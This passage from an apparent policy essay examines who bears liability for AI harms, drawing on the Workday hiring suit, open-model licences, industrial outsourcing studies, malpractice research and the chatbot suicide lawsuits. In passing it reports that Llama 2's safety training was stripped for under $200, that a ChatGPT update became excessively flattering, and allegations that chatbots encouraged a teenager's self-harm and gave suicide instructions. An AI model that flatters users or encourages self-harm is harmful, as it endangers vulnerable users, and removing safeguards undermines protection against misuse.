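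In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could choose to join. This was a preliminary step with a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), though Loring and Sevener call it class certification. By April 2026 the two sides were disputing whether a higher court should review the age claim immediately (Mealey's, *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal*, 2026). In June Lin let claims under California law go ahead (Morgan, *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*, 2026).

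More than 15,000 people have now joined the collective action against Workday. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the collective and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the filings, gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

Workday again argues that its customers were in control. It says employers made all the decisions, and that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same results from the 112 employers that used one of those features as from nearly 500 that did not. That comparison is weak evidence, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections have mostly been rejected. A proper test would compare rejection rates among all applicants, by age, with and without the software. Workday says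 the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so their expert did not analyse age.

Employers may have no right to examine a vendor's hiring algorithm, and only the vendor can retrain it. They may therefore be unable to find and correct bias, even though Workday claims in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that customers have full control of hiring.

Making both the vendor and the employer liable gives each a reason to prevent discrimination. Since October 2026, Connecticut employers have been unable to cite their use of an automated tool as a defense against a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing, but testing does not guarantee protection. If *Mobley* succeeds, vendors would face claims as well, though their contracts could pass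 the cost back to employers.

### What a developer gives up by releasing a model

A developer that releases an open-weight model can no longer see who uses it or what they ask, and cannot force anyone to update. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. But when the AI company Runway deleted its copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, other people's copies remained available.

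Users can also remove safeguards. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed in 2023 that they could undo most of the safety training in Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200. The developer's last reliable chance to prevent harm is therefore before release, when it can test the model, remove dangerous material from the training data or decide not to publish.

Licences do little to replace the lost control, and they differ mainly in what they ask of users.

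| Licence and example | Restrictions on use | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek-R1, 2025) | None | Developer disclaims all liability |
| Apache 2.0 (OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025) | None in the licence itself | Developer disclaims liability as far as the law allows |
| Llama 4 Community License (Meta, 2025) | Bans listed harmful uses | Developer disclaims liability, and users indemnify Meta against outside claims |
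| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M (Stable Diffusion 1, 2022) | Bans listed harmful uses, and users must pass the bans on | Developer disclaims liability |

Apache 2.0 also requires a company that gives its own customers a warranty to protect the original developer from any claims that result. If the intermediary promised the pharmacy accurate answers, it alone would be responsible for that promise. OpenRAIL-M gives the developer the right to restrict misuse remotely and to update the model, and it requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But the developer has no practical way to restrict or update the model once it is on someone else's computer.

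None of these licences binds the cyclist, who never accepted one, but an open release protects the developer in other ways. The cyclist would have to find out which model the chatbot used and whether the intermediary had altered it, then show that the developer should have foreseen the harm. The developer could also argue that it was not careless to leave a fault uncorrected when it had no way to correct it. An indemnity from an anonymous user is worth little, but the developer doesn't need one if these obstacles prevent anyone from suing it successfully.

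Supporters of open release say it gives control to the people who know how they will use the model. A hospital can keep patients' data on its own computers, train the model on its own cases and test a version that will not change without warning. With an API, an update may spoil a product the customer has already tested. Outside researchers can also examine an open model directly.

This argument is good for a hospital with engineers and insurance, but much weaker for a start-up with $1 million or someone who downloads a model to misuse it. Even capable users lose the benefit of a developer that monitors everyone's errors and fixes them once. Tsoy makes a similar point, that safety data usually shrinks when customers switch to open models. The European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

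Courts have so far tested these arguments mainly in copyright cases. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a federal judge in California ruled in August 2024 that artists could pursue a claim that Stability AI induced infringement by distributing Stable Diffusion. That was also a ruling on the pleadings, but it suggests that publishing a model does not automatically end the developer's responsibility for what users do with it. The same month, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that create fake nude images of real people, but not the developers of the open image models that had made such sites much easier to build. No court appears to have decided whether a developer owes damages for a physical injury caused by an open-weight model that someone else modified.

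### Who gets sued

Lawsuit counts give a rough idea of who faces claims. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers barely appear so far. This seems to contradict the prediction that deployers and intermediaries will bear most of the losses.

The kinds of claim explain part of the difference. Copyright cases are usually about how a developer trained its model, so the developer is the natural defendant however many companies use the model. Copyright cases still dominate new filings. J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) counted 42 new AI lawsuits in the second quarter of 2026, 35% more than in the first. A developer that pays for copying books does not necessarily become more likely to pay for a model's wrong answer about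 medicines.

The totals also can't show how often harm leads to a lawsuit. Dividing the 249 lawsuits by the 713 incidents gives 35%, but that is the share of incidents that reached court only if each lawsuit matches a different incident on the list. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of US federal court opinions, found that documented AI incidents and the harms that courts consider differ in both type and frequency. Court opinions also leave out many cases that settle.

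Reporting creates another bias. MIT's *Incident overview*, which accompanies a database of AI incidents, warns that voluntary reporting inevitably distorts the sample. A deepfake of a celebrity makes the news, but a pharmacy may compensate a customer without any public report. Insurers can miss such cases too. Rosanes (2026), in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*, reports that confirmed AI claims understate exposure because losses sit inside cyber, directors' and general liability policies. Deployers may therefore be paying more than the study suggests.

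Two studies of the same incidents could disagree about how often deployers cause harm if they define "deployer" differently. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, records the provider and the deployer of each system separately. Its coders work from the news articles because the databases define the two roles differently. They count a social media platform as the deployer if its own AI answers people in public, and they put a private person using a chatbot at home in a category for personal use.

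Victims' lawyers also have good reason to choose wealthy defendants. Suppose a lawyer who receives a third of any award must spend $500,000 to bring a $20 million case. The lawyer thinks a claim would have a 60% chance of success against the start-up, which has $1 million, but only 30% against the developer. The expected fee is $200,000 from suing the start-up and $2 million from suing the developer, so the lawyer sues the developer, although the case against the start-up is stronger. A count of defendants would then overstate developers' responsibility and might omit harm from small companies with no wealthy supplier.

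Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using Character.AI, sued both the chatbot company and Google. Character.AI is now in bankruptcy, according to Bot Mutiny, so a solvent second defendant can matter a great deal to families with similar claims.

Lawsuits have also grown much more slowly than AI use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that suits over frontier AI have roughly tripled since 2023, while businesses' spending on access to frontier models has grown 25-fold. The products may have become safer per dollar spent, but the gap may also exist because lawsuits often follow injuries by a year or more and because contracts may keep disputes between companies out of court.

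A better study would follow a sample of incidents for several years. It would record who could have prevented the harm, whom the victim sued, who paid in the end and how much money each company had. Insurers and companies would need to disclose private settlements. Researchers could then see whether developers that control a model pay less when another company supplies it.

### Whether developers choose distance to avoid liability

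A developer that releases its model openly gives up access fees, so doing this to avoid liability pays only if it saves more than those fees. In the medicines chatbot example, a developer that sells access and pays for all the harm buys two rounds of training, and its total expected cost is $130,000 a year. Suppose an open release would reduce its chance of being held liable to one in ten. It would then skip the training and expect to pay $20,000. Releasing the model would save it $110,000, so it would come out ahead if it was earning less than that from access. The victims' expected harm would rise from $50,000 to $200,000.

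If developers behave this way, open releases should become more common after a law raises liability for companies that sell access to models but not for those that release them openly. The increase should be largest for risky models that earn little. Researchers could test this by comparing developers covered by the law with similar ones elsewhere, before and after it took effect.

Meta has already restricted a release because of legal risk. In 2024 it said it would withhold its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the European Union because regulation there was unpredictable. The Llama 4 licence also gives companies based in the EU no rights to its multimodal models. This is evidence that law affects release decisions, although Meta was worried about regulation more than damages.

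Meta also had a commercial reason for openness. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue. A study would have to separate that motive from any wish to avoid liability. Internal documents would help, particularly if they showed lawyers recommending an open release for a model that had failed a safety test.

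When a developer sells a model through an API, its demands on customers in risky fields would be the best evidence of whether it is reducing harm or passing on the cost. Suppose it blocks medical advice in its own app but sells the same model to medical start-ups. If it requires the start-ups to have pharmacists review answers and to carry insurance, it may be relying on people who understand that use better. If it asks only for an indemnity that the start-ups could never pay, safety is unlikely to be why it treats them differently from its own app.

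## What happened when other industries contracted out dangerous work

Oil companies, chemical plants and manufacturers have long faced a choice similar to the AI developer's. They can do dangerous work themselves or leave it to a contractor or subsidiary that has less money to pay for accidents. Several researchers have studied how these companies responded when the law changed, and a few have measured the effect on safety.

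### Small firms in hazardous industries

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied workplace hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. By the time a worker falls ill and sues, the employer may have closed and paid out its money to its owners. A large manufacturer therefore has a reason to contract out the riskiest steps of production to a small company, which may no longer exist when the claims arrive.

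Ringleb and Wiggins tested this with data on small firms entering US industries between 1967 and 1980, a period that included a change in liability rules in the early 1970s. Small firms entered hazardous industries unusually fast. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to evade liability had raised the number of small corporations in the US by roughly 20%.

That estimate depends on how many small firms would have existed anyway, which is hard to know. The federal workplace safety and pollution rules that Congress created in the 1970s may also have affected large and small firms differently. Hansmann and Kraakman point out in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that the study does not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. A count of firms also can't show whether more workers fell ill.

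Two studies of pollution come closer to measuring harm. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared US states as they adopted strict liability for hazardous waste at different times. It found that strict liability made pollution releases less frequent and less severe, but only when the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution influenced which states adopted the rule. Small firms may have moved into riskier work, but there were not necessarily more of them. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* found that small firms seemed to cause a disproportionate share of spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine in states with strict liability. Strict liability made no clear difference to the number of halogenated solvent spills. Liability may therefore reduce total harm even while some dangerous work moves to firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause.

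### Oil tankers after the *Exxon Valdez*

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act, and most coastal states passed laws that set no limit on a company's liability for spills. Many in the industry expected the large oil companies to stop carrying oil themselves and hire small tanker owners with few assets. Hansmann and Kraakman cite a 1990 report that Shell planned to use outside carriers because of the liability risk.

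In *Liability and Organizational Choice* (2002), Brooks found that the large companies did the opposite. Brooks used US Army Corps of Engineers records of crude oil moved by water within the United States to measure how much of it was carried by about 20 large oil companies and their subsidiaries.

| Year | Large oil companies' share | Carried by large oil companies (million tons) | Carried by others (million tons) |
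|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 28% | 56 | 144 |
| 1989 | 29% | 52 | 129 |
| 1990 | 62% | 110 | 67 |
| 1992 | 67% | 109 | 54 |
| 1996 | 67% | 86 | 43 |

Brooks compared this with the United Kingdom, where liability for spills changed little around 1990. Large oil companies' domestic tanker shipments rose by 12% there from 1989 to 1990 and fell back the next year, while in the United States they rose by 114% and stayed high. Brooks also found that independent tanker owners stayed in the American market and that their rates soon returned to earlier levels, so a shortage of ships for hire probably did not force the oil companies to carry more oil themselves.

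The timing is a reason for caution. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990, but the large companies' share had already doubled for that year as a whole. Their share of the US tanker fleet hardly moved until 1993, although it reached 42% by 1996. Brooks attributes the delay to the cost of adding and removing ships, but then the companies must have carried twice as much oil with about the same share of the fleet, perhaps by leasing ships. A change in how the records identified a ship's operator could also explain the sudden jump. The direction of the change is more convincing than its size, partly because the oil company ARCO cited the benefits of control when it announced that it would carry all its own oil, and a senior representative of Chevron's shipping business gave Brooks a similar reason.

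Brooks's findings and the rise in single-ship companies that van ’t Veld and colleagues describe can both hold, because Brooks measured domestic cargo, while the single-ship figures cover the ownership of ocean-going tankers trading in the United States. Many large oil companies also moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries after 1990, and Brooks counts those subsidiaries as part of the large companies. Exxon's shipping business became SeaRiver, though Exxon denied that it was trying to avoid liability, and Texaco took its name off its 31 tankers. An oil company could therefore take work back from outside carriers and still try to protect its parent company from having to pay for a spill.

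### When a contractor's accident costs its customer money

Brooks's explanation is that a contractor without enough money to pay for an accident has too little reason to prevent one. If the company hiring the contractor may have to pay part of the cost, it may do better to keep the work in-house.

Brooks illustrates this with an example, whose figures are read here as thousands of dollars. A job earns $100,000 unless there is an accident, in which case it earns nothing and causes $1 million of damage. Basic precautions cost $2,000 and leave a 2% chance of an accident. Better ones cost $10,000 and reduce the chance to 1%. The company can pay for the damage in full, but the contractor has only $500,000.

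If the company does the job itself, it buys the better precautions and expects a profit of $79,000. A contractor buys only the basic ones, because it can lose no more than its $500,000. Contracting out raises the two businesses' combined expected profit to $86,000, a gain of $7,000, but the chance of an accident doubles and victims recover only half their losses.

Now suppose a court might order the hiring company to pay whatever the contractor can't. The company cannot see how careful the contractor is, and in this example it cannot profitably pay the contractor enough to take better precautions.

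| Damage from an accident | Chance that the hiring company pays the rest | Expected profit if the company does the job | Expected joint profit if a contractor does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0% | $79,000 | $86,000 |
| $1 million | 60% | $79,000 | $80,000 |
| $2 million | 0% | $69,000 | $86,000 |
| $2 million | 60% | $69,000 | $68,000 |

If the hiring company never has to pay damages, doubling them raises its gain from contracting out from $7,000 to $17,000, as Ringleb and Wiggins would predict. But if it has a 60% chance of having to pay, the same increase leads it to bring the job back in-house.

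This may explain why the two studies found opposite responses. After 20 years, a sick worker may struggle to connect a disease with the large company that once hired the worker's employer. An oil spill, by contrast, is visible at once, and the public soon learns whose oil it was. The law also made it harder for oil companies to avoid paying. Florida, for example, made the owner of the oil liable for cleanup costs the shipowner did not pay, unless the shipowner had met the state's financial security requirements.

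Tankers and barges spilled an average of about 4.6 million gallons a year in the 1980s and about 0.8 million a year from 1991 to 1996, according to figures Brooks reports. Even without 1989, the year of the *Exxon Valdez*, the earlier average was 3.8 million. The drop is not good evidence that carrying their own oil made the companies safer, because they also began to inspect hired ships more strictly, new tankers had to have double hulls, and less crude oil travelled by sea.

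### Petrochemical plants that kept their distance

A company that hires a contractor can still reduce the danger by training and supervising the contractor's workers, but this may make the company easier to sue. Brooks describes an American case in which the claimant argued that Standard Oil controlled its contractors' training and should therefore be liable for their negligence. Much of the evidence was that Standard Oil had given them safety manuals.

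The economist James Rebitzer found the same problem at petrochemical plants in a 1995 study, described in a review by the Upjohn Institute, a labour research organisation. After an accident, lawyers often tried to prove that the plant was the injured contract worker's real employer, because the plant usually had more money than the contractor. Plant managers tried to avoid this liability by leaving most safety training to the contractors, who did it less well.

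The use of contractors had become a national issue in October 1989, when an explosion at a Phillips 66 plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers and injured 232. SAFTENG's *The infamous “Process Safety Contractor Safety Study” by the John Gray Institute* recounts that the accident involved an outside contractor that had already had a death at the site that year. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, commissioned a study of the industry. The researchers surveyed plant managers, 600 directly employed workers, 600 contract workers and 300 contracting firms, and visited nine plants, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Improved Contractor Safety Training Urged*.

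Oil & Gas Journal's *Contradictions Seen in OSHA's Safety Study* (1990) describes one plant that trained contract workers itself and often supervised them. Its main contract workers and its permanent staff reported the lowest injury and illness rates in the study group. The plant also paid contract workers about as much as its own staff and made contractors meet strict safety requirements before they could bid, so training may explain only part of the low rates.

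Rebitzer's study gives good evidence of why managers kept their distance from contract workers, but the number of injuries that resulted is harder to establish. The OSHA study found that the industry's injury data left out contract workers altogether, so nobody could use the data to compare plants that trained contract workers with plants that did not.

Contract work can also be more dangerous for reasons unrelated to liability. The Upjohn Institute cites a study of a Midwestern factory where temporary workers had two to three times the injury rate of permanent workers doing similar tasks. The temporary workers complained of too little training and insecure jobs. Another study found that hospitals had more infections after they outsourced their cleaning, which put both patients and staff at risk.

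In 2024, a contractor's crew at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, was supposed to open an emptied section of pipe but opened a nearby one that still held pressurised hydrogen sulfide. Two contract workers died. Chemical Processing's *Who's Responsible When a Contractor Gets Killed?* reports that PEMEX had told the crew what precautions to take when working on the emptied pipe, but those instructions could not protect people who opened the wrong one.

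### Parent companies and polluting subsidiaries

A company that keeps dangerous work within its group can still limit its potential losses by giving the work to a subsidiary. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) studied what happened to pollution when American law strengthened this protection.

Under a federal law called Superfund, the owners and operators of a toxic site can be liable for cleaning it up. The average cleanup at the priority sites costs $43 million, which may be more than a subsidiary has. Until 1998, courts in some parts of the country made the parent company pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it only had the power to. Courts elsewhere generally made the parent pay only when it had abused the legal separation between the two companies.

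In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected broader tests for when a parent company is liable for a subsidiary's pollution. A parent is liable as an operator if it runs the polluting plant itself, but not merely because it appoints the subsidiary's directors, approves its budget and sets general policies. A parent can therefore refuse to pay for cleaner equipment and still leave the cleanup bill with the subsidiary.

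Akey and Appel compared plants in regions where the ruling reduced parents' liability with plants in regions where the narrower rule already applied. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, and they could compare plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, toxic emissions to the ground rose 5 to 9% at the affected plants relative to the others.

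The plants did not noticeably increase their output or staff, but they became about 15 to 17% less likely to reduce pollution by changing the production process, for example by modifying equipment. This suggests that they polluted more because they took less care. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, where a parent company had the most to gain from the new protection. Pollution did not increase at plants without a parent company, which makes a regional cause such as the local economy less likely.

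The study relies on emissions that plants report themselves, and pounds of chemicals are only a rough measure of harm to people. About 85% of the records show no ground pollution, so the percentage increase depends partly on how the analysis treats zeros. Even so, the study is stronger evidence than a count of small firms, because Akey and Appel measured both the pollution and the precautions, before and after a court changed the rule.

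Juyoung Lee and Pratima Bansal studied 7,400 business sites belonging to the 67 largest US chemical manufacturing groups. Each extra layer of companies between a site and its parent was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions, according to a March 2024 summary by the Strategic Management Society.

This is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because companies choose where to put their dirtiest plants. Suppose a group has one plant that emits 100 tons a year and another that emits 139. If it places the second plant one layer lower, emissions there will be 39% higher, even though the layer caused none of the difference. Lee and Bansal found that polluting sites tended to be further down when the parent had its headquarters in a state with strict environmental rules. This suggests that some groups use the layers as protection, but it does not show how much the layers add to pollution.

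### Korea makes manufacturers responsible for contract workers

South Korea changed its law in the opposite direction. Many Korean factories use workers who are employed by a contractor but work on the same site as the factory's own staff. If one of them was hurt, the manufacturer was less likely than the contractor to face legal consequences. In May 2017, after the death of a teenage contract worker at a rail company, the country began requiring manufacturers with more than 500 workers on a site to investigate, report and monitor the safety of contract workers. The safety agency also had to name the manufacturer when a contract worker was injured.

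Ha (2021), in *Outsourcing Workplace Safety*, compared sites just above the 500-worker threshold with sites just below it. The threshold applied to the number of workers in 2016, so a factory could not avoid the law by cutting staff after the change. The main sample contained 298 sites with 350 to 650 workers, 122 of them above the threshold.

The number of contract workers fell by 18.1% at sites covered by the law, relative to other sites. Manufacturers did not hire more of their own staff to replace them, so total employment fell by 1.3%. Directly employed production workers worked 2.8% longer hours. The drop in contract workers came mainly from riskier industries, as one would expect if manufacturers had been using contractors to avoid the cost of accidents.

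Ha also found that injuries fell from about 6 to 5.5 per 10,000 workers, and from about 8.5 to 8 per 10,000 contract workers. Affected companies spent more on safety, and their return on assets fell by 2.7 percentage points.

The evidence on employment is stronger than the evidence on safety. The 122 larger sites probably had about 70,000 workers in total, so the fall in the injury rate amounts to roughly three injuries a year. Ha gives the reduction in deaths as 0.09 per 10,000 workers in one passage and 0.9 in another. Ha also had no data on whether manufacturers sent dangerous work to contractors at other sites, which the law did not cover.

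The effects of liability and publicity are hard to separate. A manufacturer that ignored the reporting duty faced a fine of only 10 million won, or about $9,000, but an accident could now put its name in the news. Korea has since extended manufacturers' responsibility to more kinds of work site. The labour ministry told Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, that the companies in charge of a workplace know its dangers best.

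### What carries over to AI

The parent companies' position after the *Bestfoods* ruling closely resembles that of an AI developer that decides how much to spend on training and testing while a small intermediary faces the lawsuits. If developers respond as the parent companies did, they will spend less on safety without selling less. The change would not show up in sales figures, so researchers would need to look at the precautions directly.

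Rebitzer's finding points to another risk. A developer that tests its model on questions about medicines creates evidence that it foresaw medical use, and one that supervises a pharmacy's chatbot may look responsible for the answers. If courts treat testing and supervision as reasons to hold developers liable but excuse those that do neither, some developers will do less of both. There is no study of AI developers comparable to Rebitzer's, so how often this happens is unknown.

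The intermediary with $1 million also resembles Brooks's contractor. The developer has more reason to care about such a customer's mistakes if the public can tell whose model it was. The public can connect the developer more easily to harm from a chatbot that advertises its name, as with an oil spill, than to harm from a model that another company offers under its own brand, as with a disease that appears 20 years later.

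The comparison is less useful where one model serves thousands of customers. Suppose the start-up's chatbot has the usual 1% yearly chance of causing $20 million of harm, of which the start-up couldn't pay $19 million. Retraining the model for $40,000 would halve that chance, preventing on average $95,000 a year of unpaid harm. If the developer is liable only for what the start-up can't pay, it will retrain the model only if it expects to be held liable more than 42% of the time.

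If 1,000 such start-ups use the model, the same retraining protects all their customers and prevents $95 million a year of unpaid harm. The developer would pay for the retraining even if its chance of being held liable were only 1 in 2,000. An oil company has no equivalent, because making one tanker safer doesn't prevent spills from other ships.

Unlike a change to the model, a pharmacist's review of risky answers has to be done separately for each start-up. If the reviews for one start-up also cost $40,000 and halve the risk, the developer will still pay for them only if it has at least a 42% chance of being held liable. It would also have to check on 1,000 separate businesses, and it could not easily take over their work as the oil companies took over shipping. The older studies are therefore a better guide to precautions at the point of use than to changes in the model.

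A developer with many customers also faces a danger that the tanker companies did not. If one flaw caused all 1,000 accidents in the same year, the damages would come to $20 billion, more than a smaller developer could pay.

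## Whether lawsuits have lowered harm in medicine, consumer products and AI

Oil companies and manufacturers changed who did their dangerous work when liability rules changed. Medicine is the easiest field in which to study whether the threat of a lawsuit also makes the work safer, because US states have changed their malpractice rules at different times and hospitals keep records of what happens to patients.

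### Caps on damages in malpractice cases

Many states cap noneconomic damages, the part of an award that compensates for losses such as pain and suffering. A cap lowers what careless doctors and hospitals can expect to pay. If liability deters carelessness, injuries should rise after a state adopts a cap.

Some injuries seem to have risen after states capped damages. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compares Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which adopted caps on damages between 2003 and 2005, with 26 states without new caps. An early version, which the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed in the online law journal Jotwell, found that reported preventable injuries rose by 10 to 15% after the caps, but deaths did not noticeably increase. The published paper reports a rise in certain non-fatal injuries.

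Engstrom found the result surprising because doctors pay for so few of their mistakes. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims receives nothing. Most doctors also have insurance, and their premiums usually do not depend on their own records.

Doctors may respond more to how threatened they feel than to how much they are likely to pay. Relias Media, which publishes for hospital managers, attributes the decline in care after the caps to clinicians relaxing once they know the consequences are limited. That would fit the timing, because the decline was gradual.

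The injury counts come from hospital billing records, which miss many injuries. Hospitals that worry less about lawsuits may also record their mistakes more openly, which could raise the count without more patients getting hurt. Zabinski and Black accept that some other change in health care could explain the increase, although the results were similar across the five states.

### Why a higher standard may matter more than higher damages

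Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found that damages caps had almost no effect on the quality of care. Using hospital data from 1979 to 2005, they compared states before and after a cap took effect with states whose rules stayed the same.

They also studied states that switched from judging doctors by local customary practice to judging them by a national standard. Where care had been worse than the national average, the switch raised what the law expected of doctors.

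| Measure of harm | Estimated change after a damages cap | Largest increase in the 95% range | Estimated change after the legal standard rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | +0.8% | +6.6% | −7.6% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | +0.3% | +4.9% | −47.4% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −2.2% | +5.7% | −12.6% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −1.2% | +6.9% | −40.3% |

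According to Frakes and Jena, the difference arises because courts in malpractice cases mostly ask whether a doctor followed the customary practice of other doctors. If doctors in one area give a useful test to only 60% of the patients who need it, a doctor who does the same is fairly safe from liability, whether the state caps pain-and-suffering damages at $250,000 or has no cap. If the law starts to require the national rate of 80%, that doctor has to give the test more often.

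Doctors may also simply learn from the new standard what good care is, and Frakes and Jena could not separate this effect from the fear of being sued. In states where care was already better than average, the national standard effectively lowered what the law required, but most measures of care did not get much worse. This fits the idea that doctors keep good habits once they have them.

The sizes of these improvements are uncertain. When Frakes and Jena adjusted for other differences between states and for existing trends, the estimated fall in avoidable admissions shrank from 47% to 22%, while the estimated fall in injuries to mothers grew from 13% to 29%. States with unusually poor results also tend to improve even without a change in the law. But Frakes and Jena found no sign that the improvement began before the law changed, which makes it more likely that the law contributed.

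The two studies of caps conflict less than they seem to. Frakes and Jena's hospital data stop in 2005, just as the caps that Zabinski and Black studied were taking effect. If care deteriorates slowly, those data end too soon to show it in those states. The two studies also measured different injuries.

*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews more than 100 findings and concludes that caps on noneconomic damages generally have not harmed patients. A hospital association funded the review, and hospitals tend to benefit from caps. The review also acknowledges that a study may find no effect because its estimates are too imprecise to detect one.

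One especially strong test in the review comes from US military bases, where active-duty patients cannot sue their doctors for malpractice. Frakes and Gruber found that these patients received fewer diagnostic procedures and less costly hospital care. In a separate study of births, they found no evidence that doctors' immunity from lawsuits led to worse results. Some of the extra care that liability encourages therefore seems to protect doctors without helping patients.

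Courts may run into the problem Frakes and Jena describe if they judge AI developers by what other developers do. A developer that tests its medicines chatbot as little as its competitors do could avoid liability, however large the damages. A rule requiring a specific test on drug interactions would change what the developer has to do.

### Safer products that fewer people can buy

A company can also respond to liability by raising a product's price or withdrawing the product. Either response can increase injuries if the product was preventing more harm than it caused.

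Suppose a medicines chatbot has a million users. Its wrong answers injure five of them a year and its correct answers prevent 20 injuries, for a net 15 injuries prevented. Liability leads the developer to halve the rate of wrong answers but also to raise the price. If 40% of users leave, wrong answers cause 1.5 injuries a year and correct answers prevent 12, so the net falls to 10.5. More people are then injured overall, even though the chatbot is safer for those who still use it. If only 10% leave, the net rises to 15.75. Liability reduces total injuries in this example only if fewer than about 14% of users leave.

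The developer has little reason to make this calculation for society, because it pays for the injuries it causes and gets no credit in court for those it prevents. This matters most for products meant to reduce risk, such as vaccines, safety equipment and perhaps medical AI.

Rubin and Shepherd (2007) argue in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* that this effect is large. They compared accidental deaths, excluding road deaths, across US states from 1981 to 2000. Caps on noneconomic damages, limits on product liability and two other reforms were each associated with 2.6 to 4.9% fewer deaths. Two reforms that let courts take account of a victim's insurance payments were associated with more deaths, perhaps because some injurers then paid nothing. Overall, they attribute about 24,000 fewer deaths to the reforms.

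The evidence that limits on product liability reduce deaths is weak. In the main analysis, these limits were associated with 3.8% fewer deaths, but the association fell to almost zero when Rubin and Shepherd allowed each state to have its own long-term trend. The reductions linked to two other reforms also became statistically insignificant, and even the one for noneconomic caps became weaker. Many of the deaths counted were from falls, drownings and poisonings, which often have little to do with a defective product.

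National pricing is another difficulty. Rubin and Shepherd cite studies showing that lower liability costs reduced the prices of vaccines and prescription drugs. But they point out that companies set the prices of such products nationally, so comparing states would miss much of the effect. The 24,000 figure is therefore poor evidence that limiting product liability saves lives, though the mechanism is plausible.

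The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that low or moderate liability costs encouraged US manufacturers to do research and introduce new products, while very high costs discouraged both. At the average level, liability was associated with about 15% more research spending relative to sales. However, new products are not necessarily safer.

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a case that resembles the AI supply chain. Vitek went bankrupt after its jaw implants failed, and patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a material in the implants and had far more money. Suppliers of such materials became wary of selling to implant makers, and Galasso and Luo found that patents for new implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices. The suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly.

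A large AI developer facing lawsuits over its customers' products could make its model more accurate or stop selling to companies in medicine. Stopping sales would protect the developer and prevent some accidents, but it would remove useful products along with dangerous ones.

### The case against Character.AI and Google

Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots are the most direct test of liability in AI so far. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that Character.AI had designed an addictive product and released it to children without adequate safeguards, and that Google had helped build the technology.

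The companies asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. One of their main arguments was that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at that early stage. She also allowed claims that the app's design was defective to proceed, and kept Google in the case as an alleged component supplier.

Yao uses the case as a model for a chatbot that drifts towards encouraging self-harm without being told to. Yao thinks strict product liability suits such cases because the user never agreed to the direction the conversation took. That would make it harder for a developer to blame the user.

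The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle the lawsuit over Setzer's death, so no court will decide whether Character.AI's product caused it or which safeguard the company should have had. The settlement also ended the risk of a large award. Other developers learned that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss, but they did not learn how much losing one would cost.

### The case against OpenAI

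Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. According to TechSpot, Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 but was soon discussing suicidal thoughts with it. The family alleges that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions and that OpenAI put profit ahead of children's safety. Their lawyers said they would prove that OpenAI rushed the product to market (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

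One allegation against OpenAI bears on how companies respond to liability. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the family's claim that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in the same way for conversations about self-harm. If this is true, it is consistent with OpenAI's contracts, which cover customers against copyright claims but not injury claims. Copyright owners had also sued AI companies for years before families did.

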